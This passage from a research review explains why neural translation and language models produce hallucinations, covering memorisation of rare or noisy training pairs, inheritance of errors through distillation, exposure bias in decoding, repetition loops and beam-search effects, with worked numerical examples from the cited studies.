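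Whether memorising the label is worthwhile depends on how rare the kind is. If it makes up one photograph in every n, it should appear about once in the next n photographs, and memorising the label will help. If it is a hundred times rarer, memorising the label will almost never help. A single photograph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise the label in both. The classifier then also learns oddities and some wrong labels. Wrong labels on common kinds are easier to ignore, because many correctly labelled photographs contradict them.

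Feldman turned this into a lower bound:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · k

Here k is the expected number of one-of-a-kind training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes gets nine-tenths of the 8,500 wrong. This adds 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, to the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

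Feldman also gave a definition of memorisation that later work on translation adopted. For example i in a dataset S, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is

mem(i) = P(model trained on S predicts yᵢ from xᵢ) − P(model trained on S without i predicts yᵢ from xᵢ)

This is now usually called counterfactual memorisation. If models get an example right 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, the example scores 0.8. An easy example scores about zero because models get it right either way.

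Calculating this exactly would mean retraining the model many times for every example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 models on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the photographs scored 0.3 or more, and removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. A single stored example can decide an output, though this is uncommon. For 1,298 test photographs, about 2.6% of the test set, exactly one memorised training photograph made a large difference to accuracy.

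However, the theory may not carry over to translations, because they are not labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets, and that memorising errors may do harm when the data is very noisy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) is more favourable to the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

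### Memorised sentences are easier to upset

Raunak and colleagues applied the definition to translation, replacing the right-or-wrong score with chrF, which measures overlap between strings of letters. They trained ten small Transformers, each on about 101,000 pairs drawn at random from a German–English corpus of 160,000. On average, six of the ten models trained on any given pair. One of the highest scores, 0.94, was for a line that read "mjam" four times. The human translator had written "gobble" four times, which a model could hardly have learned from other sentences.

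They next applied the insertion test of Agarwal and colleagues to the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, placing each of 30 common words in turn at the start. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. In total, 431 insertions caused hallucinations in the memorised sentences, compared with one in the random sentences. When the researchers measured memorisation with BLEU instead of chrF, the number of affected sentences was 42 memorised and two random. When they counted only exact matches with the human translation, it was eight and four, a difference too small to show much, so the result depends on using a measure that gives credit for partial matches.

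Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, point out that this work assumes Feldman's theory holds in translation without testing it. The memorised sentences are also unusual, and that, rather than memorisation, might make them fragile. Later evidence counts against this alternative. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, ran a similar insertion test on two groups of English–Dutch models. Sentences with high memorisation scores produced a disproportionate share of the hallucinations only in the models that had trained on them.

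Neither experiment shows that the fabricated text came from stored examples, because the insertion test does not measure what the new translation contains. Memorisation may therefore explain why a translation fails, but not what replaces it.

### Four ways to corrupt a corpus

A second experiment by Raunak and colleagues addressed the content directly. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 good ones, so that about 12% of the training data was wrong. The sentences in the bad pairs came from WMT, a larger corpus separate from the good pairs. The researchers arranged the bad pairs in four patterns and trained a new model on each:

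- **Unrelated pairs.** Each of 21,000 German sentences appeared once, with an unrelated English sentence that also appeared once.
- **Repeated targets.** Each of 21 English sentences appeared 1,000 times, each time as the translation of a different, unrelated German sentence.
- **Repeated sources.** Each of 21 German sentences appeared 1,000 times, each time with a different, unrelated English sentence.
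- **Repeated pairs.** Each of 21 German sentences appeared 1,000 times with the same wrong translation.

They tested every model on the same 21 German sentences, then repeated the experiment from English into German. The table gives the number of outputs, out of 21, that copied a training sentence exactly or fell into a loop. The last column gives the BLEU score on an ordinary test set.

| Added pairs | Exact copies, German–English | Exact copies, English–German | Loops, German–English | Loops, English–German | Test BLEU, German–English |
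|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
| Unrelated pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |
| Repeated targets | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33.26 |
| Repeated sources | 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 34.03 |
| Repeated pairs | 21 | 21 | – | – | 33.89 |

The model trained on repeated pairs learned the wrong translations that appeared 1,000 times in its training data. The model trained on repeated targets had not been trained on the 21 test sentences, but it still reproduced training text. For a sentence about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future, it produced "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." Eight of its 21 outputs (38%) were word-for-word training sentences.

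Raunak and colleagues suggest that this happens because, when a thousand unrelated sources have the same target, the encoder has to represent them all alike, regardless of their meaning. Every WMT sentence this model saw had one of the 21 stock sentences as its translation, so it apparently learned to give new sentences in the same style a stock translation too. It still translated the kind of text in the good pairs almost as well as before.

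Repeated sources cause the opposite problem. The model is trained on one German sentence paired with a thousand unrelated translations, so no next word is reliably right. Raunak and colleagues suggest that this makes the decoder unstable. In 16 of 21 cases (76%), it fell into a loop. The first explanation can also account for this. The source doesn't indicate which translation is right, so the model falls back on their average. A decoder that always picks the likeliest next word from that average will favour stock phrases and may repeat them endlessly.

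The model trained on unrelated pairs hallucinated on seven of the 21 sentences but copied none of its training sentences. For the sentence about the unpleasant situation, it produced "the us, in particular, is not alone." Faulty pairs can therefore cause fluent, irrelevant output even if the model hasn't stored a sentence from them.

The effects are very large, but the test set has only 21 sentences, and two copies out of 21 in the English–German direction is weak support for a general rule. The three researchers also judged by hand which outputs were hallucinations, and they did not look inside the networks to check their explanation of the encoder and decoder. Still, every noisy model's BLEU score was within half a point of the clean model's, so a developer who looked only at this usual test score would have had no warning.

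### Copied sources

The most thoroughly studied kind of corpus noise is a target that isn't a translation of its source. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training corpora, the target was mostly a copy of the source. A web crawler can easily produce such pairs, for instance when part of a page was never translated.

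A model trained on the English–French corpus copied its source more often than the corpus did, at a rate of 2.6% with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The researchers then replaced 1% of the targets in a clean English–German corpus with copies of the source. With a beam of 20, the BLEU score fell by 3.3 points. When they replaced 10% of the targets, the score more than halved for every setting except greedy decoding.

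Ott and colleagues traced this to the probabilities of individual tokens. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, which roughly matched how often copies occurred in training, but after about three copied tokens it gave each further one a probability close to 1. Suppose a copy of twenty tokens starts with a probability of 0.02 and continues at 0.99 per token, while a good translation of the same length averages 0.8 per token. The copy's total probability is 0.02 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.017, and the translation's is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. Greedy decoding avoids the copy because its first word is improbable. A wide beam keeps that word as a candidate long enough for the copy to overtake the translation. This accounts for part of the "beam search curse", in which wider beams produce worse translations. Filtering the training data or discarding copied candidates removed much of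 the loss in quality.

Copy noise may also explain some of the outputs that Agarwal and colleagues found were still largely in German. It shows that bad pairs can teach a model a faulty procedure, in this case copying, as well as faulty sentences. The words in a copied output all come from the source, not from stored training examples.

### Which pairs a model stores

The noise experiments relied on heavy repetition or a consistent kind of error. A web corpus also contains many bad pairs that occur once and have nothing in common. Dankers and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation for five million individual pairs, one million for each translation direction from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. For each direction, they trained 40 models on random halves of the data. They then compared the average probability of the human translation's tokens between models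 that had trained on the pair and models that had not.

Pairs with rare words scored highest, followed by those whose words split into many tokens. Longer sentences also tended to score higher. Subtle errors were common among high-scoring pairs. For example, "Is this a hunting game?" was paired with a Dutch sentence that meant only "Is this a game?" Models generally learned such pairs if they had trained on them, but could not predict them otherwise.

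Models tended not to learn badly mismatched pairs, such as the English sentence "She's not a child anymore" with a German partner that meant "You spoiled the child, Matthew". They gave the targets of such pairs low probabilities even after 100 passes through the data. This is a difficulty for the second explanation, because the fabrications that most need explaining are completely detached from their source, and a model is least likely to store training pairs like these unless they are repeated. However, the models were of ordinary size and the data was fairly clean, and Dankers and colleagues expect larger models to memorise more.

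Memorised pairs also helped the model translate. When the researchers left out groups of pairs and retrained, translation quality fell most without the pairs that had high memorisation scores. Developers therefore can't remove the fragile sentences without making translation worse, as Feldman's argument would predict.

### Stored translations with a short trigger

Measuring counterfactual memorisation requires training many models, which is impractical for a large system. In *Finding Memo*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) proposed a test that needs only one. They cut off the end of a training source and asked the model to translate the rest. If it produced the complete stored translation from no more than 75% of the source, they counted the pair as memorised. They called this extractive memorisation. The two measures tend to find different examples. Earlier work on language models suggests that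 extraction finds formulaic text, while the counterfactual measure finds rare text.

They trained a large Transformer on 48.2 million English–German pairs and tested 208,242 of them. The model had memorised 520, or 0.25%. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of pairs that occurred once and pairs that occurred twice. The rate was 0.17% for pairs that occurred once and 0.32% for those that occurred twice.

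One memorised source was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", paired with a German translation that left out "Spanish Courses". When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University", "Short" or "Summer", the model still wrote only "Warum in Peru studieren?" When they changed the opening to "You study in Peru?", it translated the whole line correctly. Across all 520 sources, the output stayed the same 52% of the time when they replaced a word in the last part, 17% when they replaced one in the earlier part, and 8% when they replaced the first word. A single bad pair can therefore spoil the translation of similar inputs that never appeared in training, if they begin the same way.

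Because the opening of a memorised source triggers the stored output, changing the opening can make the model produce a new translation. Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark in front of each memorised source, translated the result and removed the mark from the output. This gave a new translation for 339 of the 520 sources, or 65.2%, and the average quality estimate for those sentences rose from 55 to 84. They had tried five symbols and reported the best. An extra token at the start had the opposite effect in the insertion experiments, where it turned good translations into hallucinations, but in both cases the model's response to a memorised sentence depended heavily on the exact opening.

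Raunak and Menezes also entered some of the memorised sentences, with altered endings, into the public translation services of Google and Microsoft in October 2022. Google translated "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and doctors" as though it ended in "gentlemen". Microsoft's Bing translated "our team is happy to be educated" as an offer to answer further questions. Raunak and Menezes concluded that separate systems can learn the same false associations from similar data.

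They gave only two such examples, both stock phrases, one from parliament and one from business correspondence. Each presumably occurs in the training data in many slightly different forms, so neither system needs to have stored the particular pair that the researchers found. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes this reading more likely. In that study, models from three families, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, were trained on identical text without duplicate passages. All three tended to memorise repetitive, predictable passages, but no two families memorised any of the same ones. If what a model memorises from single examples depends this much on its design, errors that transfer between companies probably come from phrases that are common across training sets.

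### When models learn from models

Many current systems train partly on text that other models wrote, so a stored error can spread from one model to another. In back-translation, a model translates sentences that exist in only one language, and developers add the resulting sentence pairs to the training data. In sequence-level distillation, a large "teacher" model translates the training sources, and a smaller "student" model learns from those translations instead of the human ones.

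Raunak and colleagues used their deliberately corrupted models for both distillation and back-translation. They counted a translation as a probable hallucination if it was among the 1% that matched their sources worst and either looped or also appeared as the translation of another source. The original training data contained 41 of these. Data distilled from a clean teacher contained 120, and data distilled from a teacher trained on repeated targets contained 688. When a model trained on repeated targets back-translated a million sentences, it produced 7,280, and 176,184 of its translations were shared by more than one source. The method catches few loops, so the low counts for models trained on repeated sources, such as three in back-translation, are weak evidence about their quality.

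Distillation can pass on errors even without added noise. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) compared students with baseline models of the same size trained on the human translations. The students never saw those translations directly, and their teachers reproduced only 18.4% of them exactly. Yet the students reproduced 3.4% more of them than the baselines did, and had a 57% higher rate of extractive memorisation. They also produced 13.8% more detached hallucinations and 31% more loops, although the increase in loops varied widely between language pairs.

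At the same time, the students translated the source sentences of low-quality training pairs better than the baselines or the teachers did. The teacher seems to filter out much of the noise while passing on the errors it has memorised. When Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teachers on their own most confident and accurate examples before distillation, loops in the students' output fell by about 59%.

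Training students on more varied translations can also reduce hallucination. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave students ten of the teacher's translations for each source instead of one, and most of the students hallucinated less. The exception was English into Bambara, a West African language that the teacher translated badly. There, students given the teacher's ten most probable translations hallucinated more. Having many targets for one source is therefore not harmful in itself, and the loops in the noise experiment arose because the targets were unrelated to the source.

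Results for distillation are more favourable in language models. Borkar and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of training passages and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. Among the Pythia models, the teacher did so for 0.33% of web passages, a smaller model trained in the ordinary way for 0.17%, and a distilled student the same size as the smaller model for 0.07%. The student memorised 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not.

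Different training methods may explain why this seems to contradict the translation results. Borkar and colleagues' main students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while the translation students learned from finished sentences. When Borkar and colleagues also trained a student on teacher-generated text, that student inherited 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. Finished text doesn't show how uncertain the teacher was about each word, which may be why the teacher's peculiarities survive.

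A model can also store its own errors. Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and reward them when the final answer is correct. The reward makes the whole text more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, followed such statements through the training of six open models. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and checked whether later versions of the model chose the false option more often. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for statements in rewarded texts, compared with 0.17 points for comparable statements about questions left out of training.

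The increase was almost the same for false statements that the model had immediately retracted. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a model that chooses a false option in a test wouldn't necessarily generate it on its own. However, the probability of generating the statement also rose sharply after the rewarded update. By their count, between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, so there are many false claims to store. A fabricated claim can resemble training text because the model itself, rather than a human author, wrote that text during an earlier stage of training.

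### How much of the output is really copied?

Someone who favours the first explanation can reply that exact copies are rare. Raunak and Menezes found 0.17% among pairs that occurred once, and Borkar and colleagues found less than 1% for most of their models, although one OLMo-2 teacher reached 8.9%. Both studies prompted the models with the openings of training examples, which should make copying more likely than in ordinary use. Google's sentence about the Gershonites was not an exact copy either.

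The 38% result from the noise experiments is also less decisive than it looks, because a sentence that occurs 1,000 times is both stored and very common. In the training data with repeated targets, the 21 stock sentences were the only targets paired with WMT sources, and each appeared in nearly 5% of those pairs. The model would produce the same copies if it simply gave the most common output for that kind of source. When every target in the bad pairs was different, the copies disappeared but the hallucinations remained.

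Ott and colleagues found another sign that models do more than replay their data. Models trained with a little added copy noise produced fewer exact copies than the data contained, but they also produced partial copies, which the noise had not included. The combined rate of exact and partial copies matched the noise rate. The models had spread the probability of each stored pattern over similar outputs, so much of what they learned from the faulty pairs came out as new text.

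This last finding explains how a model can write a sentence that no one has written before, but it also means that counting exact copies underestimates the influence of particular examples. Atmakuru and Goyal measured stored claims rather than stored wording, and a model could repeat the same claim in many different sentences. A model can also reproduce stored text in response to inputs that were never paired with it. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that a language model that has memorized a text in the target language can score higher when translating into it from many source languages.

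Some outputs are hard to explain by general frequency alone. In one of Dankers and Raunak's examples, an English training source reads "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic AmarillasLatinas.net". They gave the student model only the first four words, and it wrote a German version of the whole line, including the web address. The address is uncommon in German text as a whole, and its only connection to those four words is that the model had seen them together in training. The corpus may contain many similar lines from the same site, so the model didn't necessarily memorize this particular pair.

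## The third explanation: the model follows its own earlier words

In the example of the Dominican electrical industry, the first four words of a source were enough to make a model write out a whole stored line, including the web address. According to the third explanation, the opening of the output can have a similar effect. If the tokens already written begin a familiar sentence, the decoder may finish that sentence regardless of what the source means.

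The proposed cause is exposure bias. In training, the preceding words always come from the human translation, so they are excellent evidence about the next word, and the model never has to learn when to rely on them less.

### One word at a time

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical text and then gave it other kinds of text. One sentence, from a German version of the Koran, was "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to those who deny the truth"). The model translated this as "Do not drive or use machines."

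The word "nicht" (not) is common in medical German, while "Ableugner" (deniers) is presumably very rare there. "Do" and "not" are therefore sensible choices for the first two words, and they agree with the source. The third word should be something like "listen", but in medicine leaflets "Do not" usually comes before words such as "take", "use" or "drive". Suppose "drive" has a probability of only 0.2, but no other word has a higher one. Greedy decoding then picks "drive", which is the first real error.

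At the fourth step, the decoder must continue "Do not drive". Whenever those words came up in training, the source was about driving, and "or use machines" was a likely continuation. The model could predict it well from the English alone, so training did little to make it use the German. If each remaining word now has a probability of 0.9 or more, the decoder completes the leaflet sentence with much higher probabilities than at the third step, even though the source is no clearer.

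The decoder can make this kind of error even after a correct word. A similar medical model in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* had to translate a statement that Turkish production was 1.3% of Chinese production. It wrote that production was "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". "Chinese" was right, but in medical text it often begins the name of these cells, which drug makers use to produce proteins. The researchers borrow Yu and colleagues' description of the problem, in which inputs are "explained away by highly predictive output prefixes".

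### Medical models outside medicine

Such failures are common when the subject changes. *Domain Robustness* compares a neural translation system with an older statistical one. Both learned from 1.1 million medical sentence pairs and were tested on software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. One of the researchers rated 100 translations of each kind without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the source. The neural system hallucinated on 35% of the non-medical sentences and 2% of the medical ones. The statistical system hallucinated on 4% of the non-medical sentences.

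A neural model trained on all five kinds of text had an average BLEU score of 35.4 on the four non-medical kinds, compared with 11.7 for the model trained only on medical text, so the new subjects were not impossibly hard. Wang and Sennrich used the same data and had two native German speakers rate the output. Their standard models hallucinated on 33% to 35% of the non-medical sentences and 1% to 2% of the medical ones.

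These rates show that unfamiliar subjects cause hallucinations, which the first explanation also predicts. Some of the outputs fit the first explanation better than the third. The model in *Domain Robustness* translated a German line meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". This output is medical text from its first word, so no correct opening could have led the decoder into it.

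### Scoring unrelated sentences

Wang and Sennrich therefore looked for more direct evidence that the model relied too heavily on preceding words. They had the model score two translations of each non-medical source sentence, the correct one and a "distractor", which was a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. For each position, they calculated the average probability that the model gave to the next token.

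At the first few positions, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translations. After that, it gave the distractors' tokens about the same probability as those of the correct translations, even though most of the distractors had nothing to do with the source. Suppose each of the first two tokens has a probability of 0.3 in a correct translation and 0.03 in a distractor, and every later token has a probability of 0.6 in both. The correct translation is then 100 times as probable after two tokens, and the ratio is the same after twenty. An unrelated sentence is less probable only because of its opening, so once a decoder has started one, the probabilities of later tokens do not steer it away.

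The comparison also favours the distractors for a reason unrelated to exposure bias. The distractors are medical sentences and the model was trained on medical text, so their later words would be easier to predict than those of a Koran verse anyway. Wang and Sennrich report similar trends for medical sources, where the correct translation is also medical and has the same advantage. With those sources, however, the model gave the first few correct tokens a much larger lead over the distractors, which may be why it hardly ever hallucinated on medical text.

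### Minimum risk training

If the trouble comes from training only on correct preceding words, training on the model's own words should reduce it. Wang and Sennrich tested this with minimum risk training, an older method that minimises

R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ỹ P̃(ỹ|x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The first sum runs over all training pairs of a source x and a human translation y, and the second runs over a few candidate translations ỹ that the model generated for x. Δ is each candidate's loss, here one minus a version of its BLEU score against the human translation. P̃ is the model's probability for the candidate, raised to a power α and rescaled so that the candidates' values add up to one. The researchers used four candidates for each source. They set α to 0.005, which keeps one very probable candidate from dominating the sum.

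Suppose there are two candidates, one good (loss 0.2) and one unrelated to the source (loss 1.0). Equal weights give a risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, and shifting the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the risk to 0.4. Training therefore moves probability away from whole sentences that turned out badly, including those that went wrong at the third word and continued fluently.

The researchers trained their models in the usual way, then fine-tuned them with this method, still on medical text only. Hallucinations on the other subjects fell from 35% to 29%. In models trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities, they fell from 33% to 26%. In the distractor test, the gap between correct and unrelated sentences now widened at later positions. Even a small penalty per token adds up. If each correct token is 10% more probable than its rival, then after twenty tokens the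 correct sentence is about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as probable.

For the verse about deniers, the retrained model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner." This is worse English than the leaflet sentence, but the garbled last word shows that the decoder was now using the end of the source. On medical text, the average BLEU score barely changed after retraining, from 58.9 to 58.8, so an ordinary test would have shown no benefit.

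However, minimum risk training replaces the human's preceding words with the model's and also scores whole sentences instead of single tokens. Both changes may contribute to the improvement. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* reports a similar improvement, from 35% to 29%, with reconstruction, which trains a model to recover the source from its own translation. Reconstruction also uses the model's own output, but its purpose is to make the translation keep the source's content.

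### What the search adds

The decoder's search procedure affects how often a bad opening stays in the output. Wang and Sennrich measured hallucinations on non-medical text with three beam sizes, where a beam of 1 is greedy decoding.

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| With label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
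| With label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

A wide beam keeps an improbable opening long enough for its predictable later words to raise its relative score. Similarly, in the experiments by Ott and colleagues, a wide beam let copies of the source outscore good translations. The rates for beams of 1 and 50 come from 200 sentences per system, so the differences of three or four points between systems at a beam of 1 could be chance. The rise from 27% to 39% is harder to attribute to chance. But greedy decoding already hallucinated on more than a quarter of the sentences, so wide beams worsen the problem but are not its main cause.

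Beam search had the opposite effect in the insertion test by Agarwal and colleagues, producing fewer hallucinations than greedy decoding. The test added only one token to an ordinary sentence, so the correct translation probably still had high probabilities at later positions, and keeping several candidates gave the decoder a chance to return to it.

A model's most probable output is often not a familiar sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search guaranteed to find this output. Each added token lowers an output's probability, so the search can discard any partial output that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They applied it to a Transformer translating 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker.

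An empty translation can be the most probable output partly because token probabilities multiply. A translation of 30 tokens with an average probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012. The empty translation is more probable than that if the end marker has a probability of 0.002 at the first step, and it was the most probable output for almost all sources longer than 40 tokens. Ordinary translation therefore worked because the search was imperfect. A beam of 10 missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, yet its BLEU score was 30.3, compared with 2.1 for the exact search.

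Fabricated sentences are therefore the highest-rated of the strings that the search considers, not of all possible strings. Among outputs of similar length, the search favours predictable wording. A correct but unusual idea can lose to a stock instruction because its probability is split among many good phrasings, while the stock instruction has only one. Some systems divide the logarithm of the probability by the length to avoid very short outputs, such as empty translations. This can favour loops, because a phrase that repeats with a probability of 0.99 per token scores higher than a translation at 0.8 per token, however long the loop gets.

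### Repetition as a fallback

A model follows its own words most plainly when it repeats itself in a loop. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked open models, including Pythia and Llama 2, for 25 answers to questions that had at most 15, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. With greedy decoding, small models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger models invented more new answers. Longer training and training on instructions had broadly the same effect as larger size.

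Within a single list, the order was reversed. A model usually began with correct answers, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. Between invention and exact repetition, it produced text that followed a fixed pattern with small changes, such as a series of nearly identical web addresses. Choosing words more randomly reduced repetition but increased invention, so a decoder setting that reduces loops may produce errors that are harder to spot. A search for passages copied verbatim from the training data found none, which suggests that a lack of knowledge alone does not usually make a model recite training text.

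Identical repetition loops can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the outputs fell into repetition, and the models' confidence rose with each cycle. When they instead started a loop by writing the repeated phrase twice in the prompt, the models produced the same text but were much less confident at first and relied on partly different attention components.

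Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, asked why a model can't get out of a repetition loop. They repeated passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models and calculated the probability that each model would continue the repetition, which rose steeply over the first few repetitions. Many systems choose the next token only from the most probable ones, keeping just enough to reach a total probability of, say, 0.9. Once the loop's next token reaches 0.9 on its own, it is the only candidate. Under this rule, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, left the model no other token to choose at any point in the last ten repetitions.

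Without the rule, a model always had some chance of leaving the loop, but that chance was often too small to matter. If a model has a 99% chance of completing each further copy, its chance of producing fifty more is 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 60%. In 360 attempts at structured text such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit 59 times with its usual settings and 53 times when it could choose from every token.

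### How a loop starts

These measurements concern loops that have already begun. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how loops begin in models that write out their reasoning before answering. On competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding, a small model that had learned from the outputs of a larger one looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model. When the larger model took over one of the small model's answers just before its final loop, it made progress, so the preceding words alone had not forced the loop.

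They then built a simple artificial task in which a loop could arise without any influence from earlier words. A path leads from a start to a junction with five exits, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker took the correct next step 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. If a model can't learn which exit is correct, the best it can do is split the 0.7 probability evenly, giving each exit 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. A model with no memory of its earlier steps would do the same, and the Transformer they trained behaved similarly.

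In a second version, every exit was an equally good choice, but the model still kept revisiting the same ones. Part of this repetition came from a stable bias in what the model had learned, rather than from its having chosen those exits before. The model's second-ranked choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked choice.

Once a loop had started, the model's own words made it more likely to continue, and this tendency too could come from the training data. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as the model repeated the loop. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. In real models, *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that loops tend to begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse, often after a reflective phrase.

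### Does one error lead to more?

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that exposure bias can, in the worst case, make the total error grow with the square of the output's length when a model learns only from another model's correct preceding words. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If errors don't affect later tokens, an output of 100 tokens contains 0.1 errors on average. If every token after the first error is also wrong, the average is about 5.

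Real models may be far from the worst case. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a Transformer trained on Wikipedia by having it continue both human text and its own. If its own errors accumulated, it should have done noticeably better after human text, and the advantage should have grown with length. The advantage was under 1% on every measure in the main test and showed little sign of growing. The model could even recover from 120 random words, after which it wrote of a party official who "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot".

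This is strong evidence that one bad word does not usually ruin everything after it. It is weaker evidence against Wang and Sennrich's explanation, because the test measured whether a continuation was good text, and a language model has no source text to be faithful to. Wang and Sennrich were trying to explain translations that become fluent again after a bad start but still get the meaning wrong.

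Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that errors led to more errors in a task with definite answers. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. They changed some of the model's earlier answers to wrong ones and checked whether it still added the next number correctly to whatever total it had. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters.

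Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were the exception. Their accuracy stayed stable even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this was because the models had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation, and because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models that did not reason first.

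Developers now have other ways to train a model on its own words. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies the right prediction at each step. The student therefore gets corrections after its own mistakes, which ordinary training never provides. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to heavily compressed models. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that such methods work well in practice, but proposes one that takes less computation and doesn't require the student to generate text during training.

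### Where the familiar sentence comes from

Exposure bias can explain why a decoder finishes a leaflet sentence once it has written "Do not drive", but not why it could produce such sentences at all. They came from the medical training data, as the first two explanations would say. A model can also produce text that resembles its training data without a sentence to follow. He and colleagues gave theirs 120 random words, and it still produced something like an encyclopaedia entry. Minimum risk training was a direct attempt to remove exposure bias, the supposed cause of the hallucinations, but it removed only about a fifth of them in the better case.

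Wang and Sennrich claim only that exposure bias is partly to blame, and that its importance varies with the data. A fifth may underestimate its effect, because their models were trained on just four of their own translations per source sentence, all from medical texts. They therefore had little chance to learn to recover from the openings they produce when translating a Koran verse or a film subtitle. Training on the model's own translations of many subjects would test this, but it would also make those subjects familiar, which should reduce hallucinations by itself.

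The third explanation can also account for some of the errors' content. A medical corpus contains many sentences that the decoder might fall back on, and the opening "Do not" narrows them to instructions. Researchers could test this by giving a decoder the same unfamiliar source each time but forcing it to start with different words. If the rest of the sentence changes to suit each opening, the earlier words determine which familiar text appears. The speech synthesis errors that Liu and colleagues studied suggest a limit, however, because they continued even after the input text had regained its influence. A bad start can therefore last even when the model is not ignoring its source.

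## The fourth explanation: training and scoring reward an answer over an abstention

The first three explanations concern what a model writes once its output is no longer based on the input. They don't explain why the model answers instead of declining. According to the fourth explanation, a model that gains nothing by declining will guess, and a good guess looks like the training data. The argument is mainly mathematical and comes from two papers by Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala, the second written with two colleagues.

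### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. One example is whether a particular woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other people's lunches. Arithmetic is different, because a model could learn the rules and get new sums right.

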